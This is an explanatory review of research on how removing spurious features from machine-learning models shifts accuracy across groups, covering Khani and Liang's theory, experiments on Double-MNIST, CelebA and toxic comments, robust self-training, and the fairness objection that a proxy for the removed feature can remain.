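In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in training, and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Salience is the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.4 for the core feature and 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4 for the shortcuts. When only the second shortcut is misleading, M is about 2.7. Covering the first shortcut lowers it to −0.2, so the model gets this group wrong. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero, and this step harms some groups without helping any. If the second shortcut is covered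 as well, the model classifies every group correctly.

In Proposition 3, deleting one spurious feature increases the weight on another. But in the unlimited-data version of Alavi's model, the weights on the uncovered shortcuts do not change, and a group loses accuracy only because a helpful shortcut no longer offsets a misleading one. A wider gap like those on UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut.

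In simulations of the linear model, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. But when Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the model kept some weight on the covered shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Alavi also tested deep networks on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark both correlated with the type of bird. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, while covering both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. In a separate test with pictures of cats and dogs, groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered lost 8.5 points of accuracy as Alavi covered more shortcuts, contrary to the prediction that they would lose none. The network often made mistakes in recognizing the animal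 itself, and the helpful shortcuts had been correcting them.

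## What the experiments found, and the self-training remedy

The theory covers linear models and noiseless data. To test whether removing a spurious feature has similar effects elsewhere, Khani and Liang trained full and core models on three datasets that don't meet these assumptions. They ran each experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

Khani and Liang built the first dataset, Double-MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example shows two digits side by side. The target is the left digit, and the spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left digit 90% of the time. The second dataset is the lipstick task on CelebA, where the only spurious feature is a yes-or-no entry for earrings. For both, they trained a two-layer neural network on 1,000 labelled examples. Deleting the spurious feature removes only the digit label or the earrings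 entry, so the right digit and the earrings are still visible in the images.

The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments that human raters marked as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", which are replaced by a placeholder in the core model's input. The model is a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 500 labelled comments.

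### Who gained and who lost

The table gives accuracy in percent. Robust accuracy is accuracy at the most damaging value of the spurious feature. The last column gives results for the self-training remedy, described below.

| Dataset and group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Full model, robust | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 47.3 | 92.7 |
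| Digits match | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 49.6 | 96.2 |
| Digits differ | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 58.7 | 83.4 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 33.3 | 58.7 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 85.2 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 74.9 | 89.6 |

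Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy on all three datasets by about one point or less. The changes within groups were much larger. On CelebA, accuracy rose by 26 points for people who wear only earrings and fell by 11 for people who wear both earrings and lipstick. For every 1,000 people, the core model makes about 35 more mistakes than the full model on those who fit the usual pattern and about 25 fewer on those who don't. Removal therefore lowered average accuracy slightly but helped the groups on which the full model was least accurate, on both Double-MNIST and CelebA.

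Double-MNIST is more surprising, because different parts of the image determine the target and the spurious feature. But the two digits usually match in the test data too, so the core features are correlated and the guarantee in Corollary 3 does not apply.

The full model's robust accuracy was far below its ordinary accuracy, so it relied heavily on the spurious feature. For people who wear only earrings, the two accuracies are equal because the true entry is already the most damaging one. How heavily the model relied on the feature in CelebA depends partly on a design choice. Khani mentions in her post for the Stanford AI Lab that the earrings entry had a tuned multiplier, and in the linear theory a feature's scale affects how much weight it receives.

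### What the toxicity results mean for moderation

For the comments, Khani and Liang compared accuracy across the 17 identity terms. The core model is much fairer by this measure. After removal, the largest gap between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for non-toxic ones.

The largest changes were for comments containing "gay". Switching from the full model to the core model raised accuracy by 19 points on the non-toxic ones but lowered it by 40 on the toxic ones. The full model treats the word as a sign of toxicity, so it catches more abuse that contains it but flags more harmless comments. A moderator who switched to the core model would wrongly remove fewer comments from people discussing being gay, but would leave up more abuse directed at them. The core model would make fewer mistakes on these comments only if the non-toxic ones outnumbered the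 toxic ones by more than about two to one. Even then, a moderator might consider a missed attack worse than a wrongly removed comment.

Some of the 40-point drop may reflect bad labels. Khani and Liang found biased annotations, including a toxic label on "username is gay". They also note that some comments are toxic with one identity term but not with another. The rest of the comment then doesn't determine whether it is toxic, so some of the loss comes from incomplete core features, and more data can't recover it. The comments are therefore a less direct test of the theory than the other two datasets.

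How often each term appeared in toxic comments also did not determine the effect of removal, which was small for "straight" and "young" and large for "male" and "Chinese". This fits the theory, in which the relation between the target and the spurious feature does not by itself determine that effect.

Newer toxicity detectors are also more accurate for some groups than for others. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested several models, including large language models, and found accuracies from 41% to 100% depending on which group a comment targeted.

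### More training data

If the loss comes from unseen directions, it should shrink as labelled data cover more of them. Khani and Liang tested this on Double-MNIST and found that the gap between the full and core models narrowed as the training set grew, both when the digits matched and when they differed. (The text and the caption of the relevant figure disagree about which of these groups is the majority. The caption is right, since 90% of the pairs match.)

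This is the paper's most direct experimental support for its explanation. However, the dataset is artificial, and one would also expect the gap to narrow if the network were getting better at recognizing the left digit and relied less on the hint. Khani and Liang did not report the same test for CelebA, where a small network may also be unable to detect lipstick reliably in the photographs.

### How robust self-training works

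Unlabelled examples may be less expensive to collect than more labels. Khani and Liang's remedy, robust self-training (RST), uses unlabelled examples to keep the full model's accuracy without relying on the spurious feature.

The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool a model. A common defence, adversarial training, adds such inputs to the training set with their correct labels. This makes a model more robust but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2020) showed that adding correctly labelled data can lower accuracy even in noiseless linear regression.

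For example, suppose that the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and that the training data cover neither feature. The minimum-norm model gives both a weight of 0, which is correct for the second. If we add a training example in which both features equal 1, with its correct target of 1, the smallest weights that fit are 1/2 and 1/2. The model is now wrong about the second feature, so its predictions get worse for a group that varies mainly on that feature.

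RST has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use that model to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, requiring its predictions to stay the same under the changes it should ignore.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the final model's ordinary error is never higher than the first model's, and its robust error equals its ordinary error. RST picks the model whose predictions are closest on average to the first model's, among all models that fit the labelled data and ignore the specified changes. These candidates include the true rule and form a flat set, so moving from the first model to the nearest point in the set cannot increase the distance to the true rule.

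In image classification, RST reduced the tradeoff but did not remove it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised robust accuracy from 0.8% to 45.8%. Adding RST with 500,000 unlabelled images raised them to 91.8% and 58.5%.

Khani and Liang adapted the method by using the full model to label the unlabelled examples, for which both z and s are known. They then trained a new model on all the examples, using z alone. They state in Proposition 4 that the new model's weights equal the full model's effective weights on the core features if there are more independent unlabelled examples than core features. The new model therefore makes the same predictions as the full model whenever s has its usual relation to z, but without using s. The weights match because the unlabelled examples cover every direction in the space of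 core features, so only one set of weights on z can reproduce the full model's predictions.

In the earlier example with three core features, the full model gives the unlabelled inputs [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] the labels 2 and −2. A model that fits these labels and the original training example must have weights [2, 2, −2]. The first new label is correct, but the second should be 2, so the new model learns the full model's mistake.

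### Does the remedy work?

Copying the full model helps only where that model is better than the core model. If removing s would help a group, Proposition 4 implies that RST loses this benefit, because the new model has the full model's ordinary error in every group. However, changing s alone can no longer increase the new model's error.

RST recovered all the average accuracy lost by removing s on Double-MNIST, about two-thirds of it on CelebA and about half on the toxic comments, roughly as the theory predicts. Since the new model doesn't use s, its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, and is much higher than the full model's robust accuracy on all three datasets.

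The self-trained model's group results were less consistent. On Double-MNIST they were close to the full model's, as predicted. Its accuracy when the digits differ was 56.7%, compared with 64.1% for the core model, so the 0.6-point gain in average accuracy came with a 7.4-point loss for the minority. On CelebA its group results were closer to the core model's. It was right about 58.7% of the people who wear only earrings, while the full model was right about only a third of them.

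Khani and Liang point out that this smaller gap between groups departs from their theory. A likely reason is that the new model couldn't detect earrings well enough to copy the full model's use of them. The right-hand digit in Double-MNIST is much easier to recognize, which would explain why the new model matched the full model more closely on that dataset. If so, the group results on CelebA improved because the mechanism in Proposition 4 failed, and the improvement might disappear with a stronger network.

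Khani and Liang also do not show how much of the gain in average accuracy comes from the full model's labels, because they report no control in which the core model trains on its own labels for the same unlabelled examples. Self-training alone can raise accuracy. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary self-training raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4% without making the model more robust. That gain is larger than any that Khani and Liang report for RST, though the models and datasets differ.

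### A proxy for the spurious feature remains

The new model does not receive s, but in the linear theory it reproduces the contribution of s from the core features. This is a problem if s was removed because decisions should not depend on it.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley made a general form of this objection in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They studied methods that use a protected characteristic, such as gender, during training but not when making predictions. If the characteristic s can be computed from the other inputs z, so that s = g(z), then any rule f(z, s) can be rewritten as f(z, g(z)), which gives the same decisions without taking s as an input. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original. Khani and Liang's Proposition 4 describes this case, with g(z) = β∗ᵀz.

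They considered such an exact relation unlikely in practice, but an approximate one can cause a different harm. In a synthetic hiring example, past decisions depended only on work experience, and women had less of it on average and longer hair. A method designed to equalize hiring rates without taking gender as an input ended up favouring long hair. It rejected some women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and helped some long-haired men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such proxies can reinforce stereotypes, for instance by rewarding female applicants for choosing fields where women are already well represented.

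These examples concern methods designed to equalize outcomes, whereas RST is designed to preserve accuracy. But RST also uses s in training and withholds it at prediction time, so the argument about proxies applies to it. The core model may also use proxies, since it keeps all the features correlated with s, but RST deliberately trains the new model to reproduce the effect of s.

With RST, predictions no longer change when s alone changes, which is what robust error measures. This guarantee is useful for toxic comments, because two comments that differ only in an identity term get the same score. It is less useful for a characteristic such as gender, which affects many other inputs and can't realistically change while they stay fixed. Khani and Liang acknowledge that critics have raised this concern about counterfactual reasoning. RST is therefore better suited to a feature that is unreliable,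 unavailable or easy to manipulate than to one that should have no influence on a decision, even through other inputs.

### Related methods

In the FAccT paper's theory, s adds no information to z. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Khani and Liang co-authored, studies extra inputs that do add information but may mislead in new places. One task was to identify types of land cover from satellite measurements, with climate data as the extra input. The training labels came from outside Africa, and the models were tested both inside and outside Africa. Adding the climate data raised accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered it in Africa from 58.3% to 54.8%.

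In-N-Out uses the extra input, climate data, in two ways. One model takes it as input and labels unlabelled examples from the familiar regions, as in RST. A second model learns to predict the climate data from the main input, using unlabelled examples from all regions, and then trains on the original and new labels. The second model makes the final predictions and doesn't need the climate data. It reached 77.4% outside Africa and 61.5% in Africa. Self-training without first learning to predict the climate data reached 76.5% and 59.2%, so both parts contributed.

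RST and In-N-Out both require a developer to know which input to treat separately. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by hiding the parts of each image that a trained model relied on most, then training the model for one more pass through the data. On a CelebA task in which gender is a misleading clue to hair colour, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.2% under ordinary training to 78.0%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. The method can also hide useful features, since it does not check whether the parts it masks are spurious.

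MaskTune also uses the disagreement between models with and without a feature. In overparameterized linear regression, the two models agree on a new example exactly when the feature's value matches the one that the minimum-norm fit to the training data would predict from the other inputs. A developer can therefore keep both models and withhold a prediction when they disagree, instead of choosing one for everybody.

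### Later evidence from neural networks

The minimum-norm assumption fixes one inductive bias, but in neural networks the training settings also affect which features a model relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Across many datasets and types of network, higher rates made models rely less on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable. One test used a pretrained Swin Transformer, a modern image model, on CelebA.

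They suggest that networks learn simple spurious features early. With large steps, the network soon becomes very confident, even on examples where the spurious feature misleads it. The standard loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so these examples dominate the next updates and push the network away from the feature. With small steps, the network can keep the feature and memorize the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues say that this is far from a complete explanation. The mechanism also requires some misleading examples in the training data, so it offers no obvious help with directions that the data do not cover.

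This effect cannot occur in the linear theory, because gradient descent from zero reaches the same minimum-norm solution at any learning rate that lets it converge. For neural networks, the harm from removing a feature may therefore depend on how a developer trained the full model, but Barsbey and colleagues did not measure that harm.

Pretrained language models also differ in which features they use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for superficial patterns that correlate with the labels in a text dataset, removed each pattern without changing the text's meaning, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same labelled data. Their remedy leaves the patterns in the text and retrains the model's last layer on balanced groups. On a large set of online comments,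 this method reached 70.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as a version that needed people to label the identities mentioned.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a consistent tradeoff between erasing gender or race from a model's internal representation and keeping that representation useful. Strong erasure often required discarding a large part of the representation, which can damage the core features, so the loss of usefulness is not evidence for Khani and Liang's explanation. To test the explanation directly in a large pretrained model, researchers would need a feature they could delete without damaging the others, and would compare the models with and without it as the amount of labelled data grows.
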